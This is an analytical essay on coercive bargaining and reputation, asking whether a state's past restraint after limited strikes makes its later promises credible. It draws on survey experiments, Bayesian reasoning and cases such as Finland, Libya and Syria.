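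In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser recounts the Soviet campaign against Finland in 1939 as an example. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a future German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hankö, a change to the border on the Karelian isthmus, the use of Finnish ports and several islands. Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and asked repeatedly, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw that these questions were meant to find out how much they would surrender, and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union invaded on November 30. After more than three months of fighting, in which perhaps 127,000 Soviets died, Finland ceded more territory than Stalin had first asked for.

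Stalin's stated purpose was defensive and fairly specific, and he moderated his demands several times, but the Finns still didn't accept them. A strong state gains little from limiting its aims if the target expects one concession to lead to demands for another.

In a later article, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) tested the idea on more than 200 coercive threats and found that coercers with less ability to make further challenges succeeded more often. According to the abstract of an earlier talk, posted by UC Santa Barbara (2014), further challenges are likely when the challenger is close by, has a history of aggression or can project power over a distance. These features should also make a threat more frightening, which should encourage the target to give in. A theory about threats alone therefore has trouble explaining why targets facing such challengers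 resist more.

Sechser's data do not show what the targets were thinking, and Cebul and colleagues report that he acknowledges this. They agree with his interpretation but disagree with him about why a target fights. In Sechser's account, it fights to look tough and discourage the next demand. Cebul and colleagues think it has concluded that the next demand will come whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has. A reputation for restraint would help in either case, but more directly if Cebul and colleagues are right.

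The failures have rival explanations, some unrelated to promises. Sechser's own bargaining model implies that power encourages states to make larger and riskier demands, which targets refuse more often because of their size. Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that American threats now require too little sacrifice to show resolve, citing a fall in their success rate from 55 percent during the Cold War to 25 percent afterward. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, rechecked the cases and disputed three of the Cold War successes. Without them, the Cold War rate is 27 percent, so success hardly declined.

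That correction also weakens a claim by Cebul and colleagues, who suggest that American assurances became harder to believe after the Soviet Union collapsed and no rival could restrain the United States. If so, American threats should have worked better before 1990 than after. But there are only 19 cases in all, too few to show or rule out a change.

Conduct that shows resolve may also make a state's promises harder to believe. The University of Virginia quotes Sechser as finding that carrying out threats seems to bring a state few reputational benefits and "considerable reputation costs."

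### An experiment with an imagined Chinese demand

The most direct evidence on a reputation for restraint comes from a survey experiment that Cebul and colleagues ran in March 2018. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans online and asked them to act as advisers in an imagined crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. American experts explain that this means provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

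Cebul and colleagues randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others read that China did. All read that in 2020 China and Vietnam had settled a dispute over the Paracel Islands by dividing them. Half then learned that China had kept to the deal for five years, and the other half learned that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

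Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge the US military presence if Washington refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so later even if Washington gave up the islands. The first rating measured belief in the threat. Cebul and colleagues reversed the second to measure belief in the assurance. A four-point scale measured willingness to resist, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table gives the average change on each scale.

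| What respondents read | Belief in the assurance | Belief in the threat | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger in the region | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | No detectable change | −0.29 |

The results match the theory closely. Chinese power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, while a record of restraint made the assurance more believable and did not change belief in the threat. When Cebul and colleagues adjusted for respondents' age, party, education and other traits, the record made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. In a further analysis, part of this effect appeared to come through greater belief in the assurance. The effect of the record was about the same whether China was the stronger or the weaker side.

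But power still helped China overall. It affected the threat about twice as much as the assurance, so respondents were less willing to resist a strong China than a weak one. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent began by thinking China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make a difference. When a state is already dropping bombs, there is little doubt left about whether it will use force, so extra power might do it more harm than good.

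The record had a modest effect on belief in the assurance. On its own, it explained about 2 percent of the variation among respondents. Average belief rose from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not." People who read that China had kept its word to Vietnam for five years still thought, on average, that it was about as likely as not to leave the United States alone.

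Even that difference may overstate what a good record adds, because the comparison group read about a China that had settled with Vietnam and then asked for more, rather than a China with no record. The 0.34 is therefore the difference between a good record and a bad one, and the experiment can't show how much of it came from respondents rewarding restraint and how much from their punishing its absence. An adversary deciding whether one earlier act of restraint should raise its trust needs a comparison with no record.

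The respondents were also citizens, who had no responsibility for the outcome and no intelligence reports to read. Cebul and colleagues think this makes the experiment a harder test, because experienced leaders are more likely than the public to think ahead about an opponent's next demand. They repeated the analysis on respondents who more closely resembled policymakers and got similar results. Neither the argument nor the repeated analysis fully settles whether leaders would respond the same way, because a leader may think further ahead but also have many more reasons to dismiss the record, such as a belief that China spared Vietnam because it was busy elsewhere.

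Some evidence suggests that leaders judge promises by past conduct. Cebul and colleagues quote Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister under Saddam Hussein, complaining about UN weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Aziz said that "you hit us in the past" and were now threatening to attack again, so Iraq had no guarantee of safety whether or not it complied. Aziz had an obvious interest in making this complaint. It also concerns a record of attack, and a government may learn distrust from one attack more quickly than it learns trust from one act of restraint.

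The experiment differs most from a limited strike in the kind of record it used. Respondents read that China had reached a settlement with Vietnam and respected it for five years. They knew what China had agreed to, so they could easily see whether it had kept its word. A state that bombs a target and then stops has often made no agreement, so its adversary has to work out what the state wanted and whether it could have continued. The experiment supports the claim that people can infer a state's restraint from its past conduct, but a past airstrike is probably less clear evidence of restraint than the record Cebul and colleagues gave their respondents.

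### Pauly's assurance dilemma

Pauly developed a less hopeful account in a 2024 article on the Iranian nuclear negotiations, summarized in the Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), and in the book that followed. Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the trade-off in which steps that make a threat more believable make the promise not to punish less believable. Sending home aircraft massed near a border, for example, would reassure the target but remove its reason to comply. Pauly counted, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987.

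Cebul and colleagues believe that a state can build a reputation for restraint without weakening its threats, and their experiment supports this view. Pauly thinks that reassuring gestures may make a coercer look irresolute. Whether they do may depend on the gesture. Keeping a treaty with Vietnam does not suggest that China is afraid to fight, but breaking off a military campaign may look like weakness, as the American halt in 1991 did to Saddam.

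The first reason Pauly gives for why targets fear punishment after complying is that some coercers are insincere. Some use diplomacy as cover for an attack they have already decided on, as Japan did when it kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after choosing war. Others would benefit from punishing a target that has already complied, because this weakens an enemy or sets an example.

In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and its crew of about forty. By Pauly's account, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release. He wanted to show other governments that the United States would decide how much danger they faced if they provoked it, and recommended acting "ferociously." He told his colleagues, "we should not give the impression that we will stop."

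Kissinger was trying to build a reputation for resolve and thought stopping would harm it. This concern pushed him toward more strikes, as it may push any government that has many possible enemies watching and only one target to reassure. The record of these meetings shows what one powerful adviser wanted, but it does not show that Cambodia or anyone else trusted American promises less afterward.

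Even a sincere coercer may have several disputes with the same target, which then fears that conceding on one will not spare it punishment over another. Pauly calls these entangled demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments pressed South Africa both to give up its nuclear program and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that nuclear concessions would bring no relief from sanctions, because apartheid would keep them in place. Saddam likewise concluded in the 1990s that accepting weapons inspections would bring Iraq no relief, telling his advisers that it could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

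A new dispute can also upset a bargain after both sides have begun to carry it out. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees, and the United States allowed $6 billion in Iranian oil revenue to move to accounts in Qatar. Before Iran had used any of the money, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. Washington then pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again, and Iran lost the benefit of an exchange it had honored.

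The coercer may also have partners who can strike on their own. In 1757 the French general Montcalm accepted the surrender of a British garrison of 2,300 at Fort William Henry, in present-day New York, and allowed it to withdraw. His Native allies had not agreed to these terms and felt that the French had cheated them of their spoils. They attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties. Pauly argues that Israel posed a similar problem for the Americans negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, because Israel took no part in the talks and could have attacked Iran regardless of the deal.

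The striker's own record is mainly evidence of whether it is sincere. If the United States once bombed a country and stopped, that country has some evidence about American aims, but it has learned little about what an American ally will do or whether a dispute over hostages or missiles will lead to more bombing. Pauly recommends remedies other than building a record: a coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, control possible spoilers, and show the target how much it already knows, so the target need not fear that a confession will provoke new demands.

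### Libya from 2003 to 2011

The United States and Britain used some of these remedies with Libya. Qaddafi feared that they meant to disarm him and then attack, and the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam in 2003 increased this fear. Pauly finds that after each of these events Qaddafi asked for more assurance rather than simply giving in. The two governments shared intelligence from inside the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market, so that Qaddafi would know that a full confession would tell them nothing new. They also kept out parties who might have wrecked the agreement. According to Cebul and colleagues, before Qaddafi dismantled the program, he asked more than once for a promise that Washington would not try to remove him from power, and he got it each time.

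Pauly says that the two governments broke their bargain with Qaddafi when they helped to overthrow him in 2011, while Cebul and colleagues say only that they arguably did. One could defend the governments by saying that they gave the assurance in exchange for Qaddafi giving up his nuclear program, and that they intervened because of his war against his own people. That distinction would not have reassured Qaddafi, who had wanted to know whether he would survive.

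For about eight years, though, the United States and Britain had kept the promise. Their record of restraint was long, recent and toward the same man, which made it better in most respects than what a state usually has after a single limited strike. Yet anyone who used it in early 2011 to predict that they would not attack Qaddafi would have been wrong. A new conflict gave them a reason to act that had not existed in 2003, and Qaddafi no longer had the program that might have deterred them.

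The 2011 war also shows how a believable limit can weaken a threat. Sechser argues that American coercion failed that year because Qaddafi knew how little the United States was willing to do. President Obama had said publicly that he would not send ground troops, and Qaddafi believed him. If Sechser is right, this made it easier for Qaddafi to refuse Obama's demands. Obama's limit applied to his means and not to his aims, so a promise to stop after hitting a named target might not have the same effect. But this is a real case in which a promise of limits reduced the coercer's leverage, an effect that Pauly's theory would predict but that did not appear in the experiment with China.

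Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program only four years after the intervention in Libya. If governments judged promises mainly by the coercer's record, that intervention should have made it very difficult for the United States to negotiate another disarmament agreement. Pauly attributes the agreement with Iran partly to how the Obama administration handled the talks, keeping the nuclear dispute apart from those over missiles and foreign policy and limiting Congress's role in sanctions relief. Pauly also finds that Iran came to the table only after the threat of an Israeli attack was no longer credible. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop a nuclear program by economic or military threats, and in 15 of them the target made at least some concession. Some of these concessions were small or temporary, and Pauly does not offer the count as proof of his theory, but it does show that governments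 have given up things they valued to coercers with little or no reputation for restraint.

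## What a past stop proves

Suppose a state bombs an air base, could easily bomb ten more targets, and stops. The adversary can treat the stop as good evidence of limited aims if a more ambitious attacker would have continued in the same position, but it shows very little if that attacker would probably have stopped too. Yoder's general rule is that a peaceful gesture is believable to the extent that making it would hurt a dishonest sender, regardless of how much it hurts an honest one.

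### One stop, three stops and a failure

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Dafoe and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for studying reputation, because a government that wants to draw consistent conclusions should try to approximate it. They doubt that governments always succeed.

Before the stop, the adversary believes with probability *L* that the striker has limited aims. A striker with limited aims would stop with probability *a*, and an ambitious one with probability *b*. After a stop, the adversary should believe with probability *La* / (*La* + (1 − *L*)*b*) that the striker has limited aims.

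In this illustration, the adversary initially sees a 50 percent chance that the striker's aims are limited, and a striker with limited aims stops 95 percent of the time. If an ambitious striker stops only 20 percent of the time, one stop raises the adversary's estimate to about 83 percent. If an ambitious striker stops 90 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to about 51 percent. The table extends both cases.

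| What the adversary has seen | Belief in limited aims if ambitious strikers stop 20% of the time | Belief in limited aims if they stop 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One stop | 83% | 51% |
| Three stops | 99% | 54% |
| One stop, then a failure to stop | 23% | 35% |

The 99 percent figure is too high for most real cases because it is calculated as if the three stops were independent. A striker may stop all three times because it is short of the same missile, in which case the second and third stops add little evidence beyond the first.

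The table also shows why one failure to stop can outweigh many stops. Ambitious strikers may stop too, so a stop never rules out ambition. But a striker with limited aims almost always stops, so a single failure is hard to reconcile with limited aims. When ambitious strikers stop 90 percent of the time, each further stop raises the odds of limited aims by about 6 percent, while a failure cuts them in half. It would then take about thirteen more stops to bring the odds back to where they were.

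Germany in the 1930s followed this pattern. Yoder recalls that the Nazi government reassured the Allies by saying its aggression was meant to reunite ethnic Germans. Its moves into the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland fitted that account, but a leader who planned to conquer far more would have begun with the same places. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands, where most people were not German. A leader who wanted only to reunite Germans would hardly have done that. Within about two weeks, Britain guaranteed Poland's independence.

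A failure to stop does less damage if strikers with limited aims also sometimes carry on, which they might do because stopping early can leave them less secure. If they stopped 70 percent of the time and ambitious strikers stopped 20 percent of the time, one stop would raise the adversary's belief that a striker's aims are limited from 50 percent to 78 percent, and a later failure would lower it to 57 percent. An adversary can also be wrong to conclude that a state has broad aims because it presses hard on one issue. Yoder notes that the United States competed with Britain over several disputes in the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, yet the two countries' aims on wider questions turned out to be largely compatible.

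The starting belief also matters, and states that bomb each other rarely start out neutral. The same stop that raises a neutral observer's belief to 83 percent raises an adversary's from 10 percent to only about 35 percent.

Dafoe and colleagues leave open whether real reputations collapse after one deviation or erode gradually. They cite psychological work suggesting that people change their beliefs too little until a large shock, and then too much. An adversary who reacted this way would give the first few stops less credit than Bayes' rule implies and would overreact to the first failure.

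### Other explanations for a stop

In practice, the adversary doesn't know *b*, the probability that an ambitious striker would have stopped. It has to estimate *b* by considering what besides restraint could have ended the campaign.

The striker may have stopped because it ran out of targets. Even an ambitious striker will stop bombing centrifuge halls once it has destroyed every one it can find. The adversary can check this explanation better than most because it knows what survived. If the adversary's refineries and command posts were still standing within easy reach, an ambitious striker had a reason to continue.

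A shortage of munitions is harder to check. Governments keep their stocks secret, and a government that has run out has a strong incentive to describe the halt as restraint.

The striker may also have stopped because the adversary's air defenses were shooting down too many of its aircraft or the adversary's missiles were reaching its cities. This explanation appeals to the adversary because it credits its own armed forces. A government that has told its people it forced the enemy to stop will find it awkward to conclude in private that the enemy never meant to go further.

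States sometimes stop a campaign because an ally forces them to. Britain and France halted their attack on Egypt in 1956 largely because the United States put financial pressure on Britain. When Costa Méndez, the Argentine foreign minister, later took Suez as a sign of how Britain behaved, he was generalizing from a stop that an ally had imposed. When Britain fought Argentina in 1982, the United States came to support it.

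An ambitious striker may also stop because it expects to do better later. Yoder argues that early aggression by a rising state with hostile aims would reveal those aims and provoke opposition that could end its rise. In the early 2000s, American observers could not infer much from China's cooperation, since a hostile China would also have cooperated to keep growing. A striker that is waiting for new bombers, or for its target's friends to lose interest, has a similar incentive to stop.

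Of the five explanations, this is the hardest for an adversary to rule out, because a pause before a second campaign looks like peace until the campaign begins. As a partial remedy, Yoder suggests imposing limited containment whatever the other side does, so that it gains less by pretending. A country that has just been bombed might do the equivalent by rebuilding its air defenses regardless of the striker's promises, but the striker may then treat the rebuilding as a reason to bomb again.

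An adversary can be confident of another stop even if it has learned almost nothing about the striker's aims. In the example where ambitious strikers stop 90 percent of the time, the adversary should put the chance of another stop at about 93 percent. That is higher than the 82 percent after the more informative stop, but it depends on whatever held the striker back still being in place. If that constraint disappears, so that ambitious strikers stop only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 59 percent.

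A stop is therefore most informative when the striker was strong, the target was exposed and nobody was urging the striker to quit. Dafoe and colleagues cite a related argument by George Downs and Michael Jones that observers will draw broader lessons from an act the more it goes against the actor's apparent interests. Yoder similarly argues that a declining power has probably already revealed its preferences through its behavior at peak strength, when it faced the fewest constraints.

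### Mercer's theory of welcome and unwelcome conduct

An adversary could accept all this and still misjudge the evidence. Premise 2 of the argument from past restraint requires the adversary to see the stop as a sign of a lasting trait, and there is a psychological reason to doubt that it will. Mercer's *Reputation and international politics* (1996) compares how well deterrence theory and social psychology explain the way reputations formed in crises before the First World War. According to the psychological theory, observers attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they like to its circumstances.

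NIDS's *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a survey from the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, illustrates the theory with an alliance. If one state protects another, the protected state attributes this to something external, such as its own economic value to the protector. If the protector fails to act, the abandoned state blames the protector's weak character. A state can therefore earn a reputation for weakness among its allies, but not one for resolve. Adversaries dislike firmness and attribute it to character, so a state can look resolute to them, but they welcome a retreat and attribute it to the situation.

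Applied to limited strikes, Mercer's theory implies that an adversary will attribute the bombing to the striker's character and the halt to its circumstances. Even after four limited strikes, the adversary would therefore see evidence that the striker is aggressive but none that it is restrained.

Mercer gives a chapter each to the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 and the Agadir crisis of 1911. The first began when Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier to challenge France's growing hold on Morocco. He read a statement there that stressed Germany's "altruistic" attachment to Moroccan sovereignty and free commerce, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Moroccan Crises 1905-1911* (2014). Germany gained very little. Britain and France were unsure afterward whether Germany had been prepared to fight, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Moroccan Crises*.

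In the Bosnian crisis, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Russia objected but gave way under German pressure. Germany and Austria-Hungary welcomed the retreat, so Mercer's theory predicts that they would attribute it to Russia's circumstances, such as its recent defeat by Japan, and not to a general tendency to give way. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, then accepted land in central Africa and left Morocco to France.

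Mercer concluded that people do not reliably expect others to keep acting as they have before, and he later added evidence from the Korean War. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, quotes Mercer as writing that the leaders he studied did worry about their reputations, but often mistakenly. Mercer's example is Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake in Korea.

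The prewar cases also show that an adversary may be right to attribute a state's restraint to circumstances. Russia gave way in 1909 but went to war in 1914, after it had rebuilt much of its army. Germany accepted a poor settlement over Morocco in 1906 but confronted France there again in 1911. World History Encyclopedia reports that a powerful German faction regretted the missed chance to seize a colony and wanted expansion even if it meant war.

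### Objections and experiments

Harvey and Mitton object that Mercer, like Press and Hopf, tested too rigid a version of deterrence theory. Dafoe and colleagues point out that an observer could consider several past crises and give more weight to those that resemble the present one. Mercer's cases count against the rigid version, but much of what he found is consistent with an adversary who, after a state stops once, raises its estimate of the chance that the state will stop again from 50 to 60 percent.

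Documents from a crisis, such as the archives Press used, understate what officials already took for granted. Leaders who care about their reputation also tend to back down where it does them the least harm, so a historian who studies those retreats will find that they did little harm. The same selection affects records of restraint. Strikers tend to stop when stopping is easy, so most stops in the historical record are of the less informative kind.

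NIDS reports that Dale Copeland questioned how Mercer decides which states count as outsiders. Long-standing allies may see each other as members of one team, in which case the bias that damages a protector's reputation need not apply. A government being bombed is unlikely to see the striker as a teammate, so this objection does little for the striker's reputation with its target, though it may matter for friendly countries that are also watching.

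A deeper problem is that bias is hard to tell from good judgment. In Bayes' rule, Mercer's adversary sets *b* too high by assuming that almost any striker would have stopped, so its belief moves to 51 percent when it should have moved to 83. But an adversary that reaches 51 percent may have estimated *b* correctly. Nobody can call it biased without knowing how an ambitious striker would have behaved.

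In an everyday version of this problem from Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), a museum visitor drops five dollars into a pay-what-you-can jar while a stern staff member looks on. An observer can't tell how generous the visitor is, because the staff member's presence might explain the gift. Many psychologists have held that observers give too much weight to character in such cases, a tendency called correspondence bias. Walker and colleagues reviewed the classic experiments and found the results consistent with unbiased reasoning under uncertainty.

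Their conclusion weakens the case for treating Mercer's pattern as a mistake. The older view, that people generally overrate character, doesn't help him much either, because it implies that an adversary would give the striker too much credit for stopping. Mercer's theory requires people to overrate character when they dislike what someone has done and underrate it when they approve.

Some experimental evidence supports a lopsided pattern of this kind. In the first experiment in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 participants read short fictional stories and said what the main character would do. They expected the character to choose a worse course of action than the one they themselves preferred. The participants were judging invented individuals, though, and people may judge governments differently.

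*The Price of Peace* (2019) offers more relevant evidence, from survey experiments about the nuclear deal with Iran. Even when a signal was costly to send, people were more likely to accept it if it fitted their existing beliefs. If officials react the same way, a stop will most reassure those who already thought the striker's aims were limited. This can be rational. Dafoe and colleagues note that Bayesian reasoners also interpret evidence in light of their existing beliefs, so two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event.

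Governments also deliberate in groups, which may make them slower to learn. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less after receiving new information. The experiment measured only beliefs about resolve. If groups are equally slow to revise their beliefs about aims, a government's first impression that a neighbor is aggressive could persist through several stops.

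Other evidence counts against Mercer's strict claim. NIDS reports that when Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter had pairs of people play a deterrence game repeatedly, the players gradually built reputations for resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found that states that yield attract more challenges, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which adversaries learn nothing from a retreat.

The experiment by Cebul and colleagues on an imagined Chinese demand can't show whether keeping a deal makes later promises more believable, because it compared a kept deal only with a broken one. A follower of Mercer would also expect the gap they found, since respondents would attribute the broken deal to China's character and the kept one to circumstances.

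On present evidence, an adversary probably gives a past stop less credit than the striker thinks it deserves. But it isn't clear that the adversary gives it no credit at all, or that giving it less is a mistake.

### When restraint looks like weakness

In Mercer's account, the adversary attributes the stop to circumstances. Another kind of adversary believes that the stop reveals the striker's character and concludes that the striker is weak.

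Yoder distinguishes two ways governments end up in conflicts that both would rather avoid. In the first, each side's goals are acceptable to the other, but misplaced distrust makes them compete or fight. In the second, the two sides dispute something, and one presses too hard because it underestimates the other's willingness to fight. Evidence that the striker wants little helps prevent the first kind of conflict, while evidence that it will fight for what it wants helps prevent the second.

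Yoder also distinguishes how much a state wants (the content of its goals) from how badly it wants it (their intensity). A striker that stopped may have wanted only the target it hit, or it may have wanted much more, but not badly enough to keep fighting for it.

A second invented example shows how hard it is to tell limited aims from fear of losses. Suppose an adversary thinks three types of striker are equally likely. A striker with limited aims stops 95 percent of the time, an ambitious and determined one 20 percent, and an ambitious one that fears losses 90 percent. After one stop, the adversary should put the chance that the striker is ambitious and determined at only about 10 percent, but the chance that it has limited aims at 46 percent and that it is ambitious but fears losses at 44 percent.

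The adversary's best response depends on whether the striker stopped because its aims were limited or because it was weak. The adversary can safely wait if the aims were limited, but it may gain by retaliating or rebuilding quickly if the striker was weak. If it wrongly guesses weakness and retaliates against a striker that had finished, the striker has a reason to hit harder, partly to correct that impression. The adversary may then take the second round of bombing as proof that the aims were never limited. The stop would then have contributed to both of the failures Yoder describes, since the adversary first underrated the striker's resolve and then wrongly distrusted the striker.

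This misreading conflicts with Mercer's theory, which predicts that an adversary will explain a halt by circumstances because the halt is welcome. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) argues that militant Islamists' perceptions of American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world since the 1980s do not fit his claim that welcome conduct creates no reputation for irresolution. It proposes instead that observers' biases also undercut any reputation for resolve when the intervening power stands firm. Saddam's view of the American halt in 1991 fits this account better than it fits Mercer's. People who expect to outlast a stronger enemy have a motive to see its restraint as fatigue, because their strategy depends on the enemy tiring.

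The same ambiguity arises when the side that was bombed holds back, as Iran did in 2025.

A striker is less likely to look weak if the adversary believes it would fight hard for its limited aim. Yoder argues that the coercer must signal intermediate compatibility, meaning that its goals are hostile enough to make the threat serious but not so hostile that the target expects punishment whatever it does. Harvey and Mitton's account of Syria in 2013 suggests that this is possible. By their count, the United States had failed to respond to 11 chemical attacks by the Syrian military before the sarin attack near Damascus that August, which killed 1,400 people. President Obama then threatened air strikes. A Senate committee approved a draft resolution that limited the operation to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and Secretary of State John Kerry called the planned strikes "unbelievably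 small."

Bashar al-Assad admitted for the first time that Syria had chemical weapons and agreed to give them up, though critics had said that such a small threat would achieve nothing. Harvey and Mitton believe that he and his Russian backers still considered an American air campaign too dangerous to risk, whatever its declared limits. Russia's eagerness for a deal helped, and the concession was incomplete, since Syria was later found to have kept the ability to use sarin. But Assad did not take the declared limits to mean that he could ignore the threat. The United States had made clear what the strikes were for and had warships in the eastern Mediterranean ready to carry them out.

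## Whether a record carries over to new leaders and higher stakes

An adversary may accept that the striker freely chose to stop last time, and that the choice showed something lasting about the striker, but still doubt the next promise. The leader who stopped may have left office, or the next target may matter far more to the striker than the last. Even a government whose aims have not changed may now gain more by breaking its word than by keeping it.

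### Leaders and states

In 1982 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a president who acts boldly changes what other governments expect only of that president or also of later ones. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's count of disputes showed no detectable difference when leaders changed, which suggests that the reputation belongs to the state. The results of experiments are more mixed.

For *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Renshon, Dafoe and Huth described a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B to 1,804 Americans recruited online. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B, and whether A's current leader or a predecessor had been in charge during those disputes. They also varied the balance of power and whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy. Respondents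 then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

A record of firmness raised the average estimate of the chance that A would stand firm from 35 to 80 percent. When the leader had complete control, A's past conduct moved the estimate by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a predecessor had been responsible, so a change of leader removed nearly half of the record's effect. When the leader had very little control, the gap between the same leader and a new one was 16 points rather than 23.

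A second experiment used a detailed scenario, adapted from a Brookings Institution war game, in which nuclear talks between the United States and Iran had collapsed and the US Navy had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. A record of firmness raised respondents' estimate of the chance that Iran would stand firm from 32 to 66 percent. The record's effect was 11 percentage points larger if the same Iranian leader was still in office and was influential, and 5 points larger if the same leader was not influential. The leader accounted for less of the effect than in the abstract version, perhaps because respondents already had opinions about Iran as a country.

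Renshon and colleagues explain these results by supposing that observers attach a reputation to whoever makes the decision. A dictator's record should be mostly personal, while the record of a government constrained by a party or a parliament should outlast any one leader. The balance may also vary by subject within one country, because a democratic leader usually has more discretion in national security than in monetary policy. If successors come from the same schools and the same political circle, observers can reasonably expect similar behavior. American officials reasoned this way after Stalin's death, weighing Nikita Khrushchev's forceful personality against the party system around him. According to one record, he lacked Stalin's "measure of arbitrary control."

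*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) reports growing agreement that reputations attach to both states and leaders, citing Lupton (2020) and Wu and Wolford (2018) as well as the experiments. Researchers using experiments and those using dispute data both find that a state's record survives a change of leader. They disagree only about whether it loses some of its force, so their findings conflict less than they first appear to.

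A difference in design could account for this. In the experiments, respondents learned exactly who had been in charge and how much power that person had, while everything else was held constant. The dispute data combine two centuries of monarchs, presidents and weak prime ministers, some of whom handed power to close allies. Averaging across these cases could hide a loss of nearly half the effect in some and almost none in others. Rivals are also more likely to test new leaders, according to research by Scott Wolford that Renshon and colleagues cite. A state that had yielded might therefore shed part of its bad reputation when its leader left, yet face as many disputes as before because the successor was unproven.

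This explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, leaders' personal reputations should be easier to detect in autocracies, where one person decides more. Renshon and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found this pattern. Their experiments have the same limits as the one on an imagined Chinese demand, and a bonus payment for remembering the details may have made them stand out more than they would in a real crisis. The experiments also concern resolve. If the theory holds for restraint too, an adversary should treat a halt in bombing as largely the act of the person who ordered it, because leaders have unusual discretion over when to stop.

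### Promises that outlast the person who made them

Leadership turnover matters more the longer a promise has to last. A promise like "This strike is all we will do" is tested within days or weeks, almost always under the leader who made it. But "No more if you do not rebuild" may have to hold for ten years and through several governments, so one leader's record supports it much less.

Myerson points out that a leader who makes a strong public promise stakes their own political reputation on it. If the country later breaks the promise, its first step toward recovering its reputation may be to remove that leader from office. This gives the adversary some security while the leader remains, but a successor has no such personal stake in the promise. Myerson thinks democracies can carry promises over to new leaders because a new governing party answers to the same voters, who may insist on consistency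 if they understand what their country gains from being believed. But he observes that voters tend to care more about threats than about promises, so they are more likely to hold a new government to its predecessor's threats.

Some national reputations seem to outlast administrations. Cebul and colleagues contrast Donald Trump's personal reputation for unpredictable foreign policy with the United States' reputation for refusing to negotiate with nonstate groups that take Americans hostage. An adversary could look for similar continuity in a state's record of limited strikes. Three decisions to stop, made by leaders of rival parties, would be better evidence of how the next government would act than three made by one prime minister.

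A new leader may have no record abroad. Goldfien and colleagues argue that foreign governments can learn from the leader's conduct at home instead, provided that the losses involved resemble those of war and the leader cares deeply about the outcome. They cite President Reagan's firing of 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, which reportedly impressed Soviet officials. In their main experiment, violently suppressing protests raised expectations that a leader would stand firm abroad about as much as fighting in an earlier international crisis did. A supplementary experiment again found that conduct at home affected expectations, but no single domestic choice had as large an effect as a crisis.

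These findings are also about resolve, but Goldfien and colleagues cite Andrew Kydd's discussion of how ideological moderation and the treatment of minorities at home affect whether foreigners expect restraint. For an adversary facing an untested leader, that leader's ideology and treatment of minorities may be better evidence than a predecessor's bombing campaign.

### Good behavior while little is at stake

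The same leader may still behave differently when more is at stake. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modeled someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only by acting reliably. The person with uncertain motives benefits from building a reputation, and may at some point also benefit from exploiting it.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe two versions of the model. In one, an adviser passes information to a receiver over many rounds, and the stakes of each round are random. In the other, one player decides how large a loan to make, and the other, who may be a friend or an enemy, decides whether to invest the money or default. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarizes models of the first kind, which assume that a friendly adviser is honest. In these models, a hostile adviser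 sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A simplified version with two rounds shows the reasoning. Suppose an adversary thinks a striker is equally likely to be ambitious or to have limited aims, and that a striker with limited aims always stops. An ambitious striker would gain 1 by going on in the first round. It would gain 10 by going on in the second, but only if the adversary has relaxed its guard, for example by leaving its missiles in known depots. The striker values a second-round gain at 90 percent of the same gain in the first.

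1. In the second round the striker has no later round to protect, so an ambitious one will attack if the adversary has relaxed.

2. In the first round, the ambitious striker compares 1 now with 9 later (90 percent of 10). If it expects the adversary to relax, it stops and waits.

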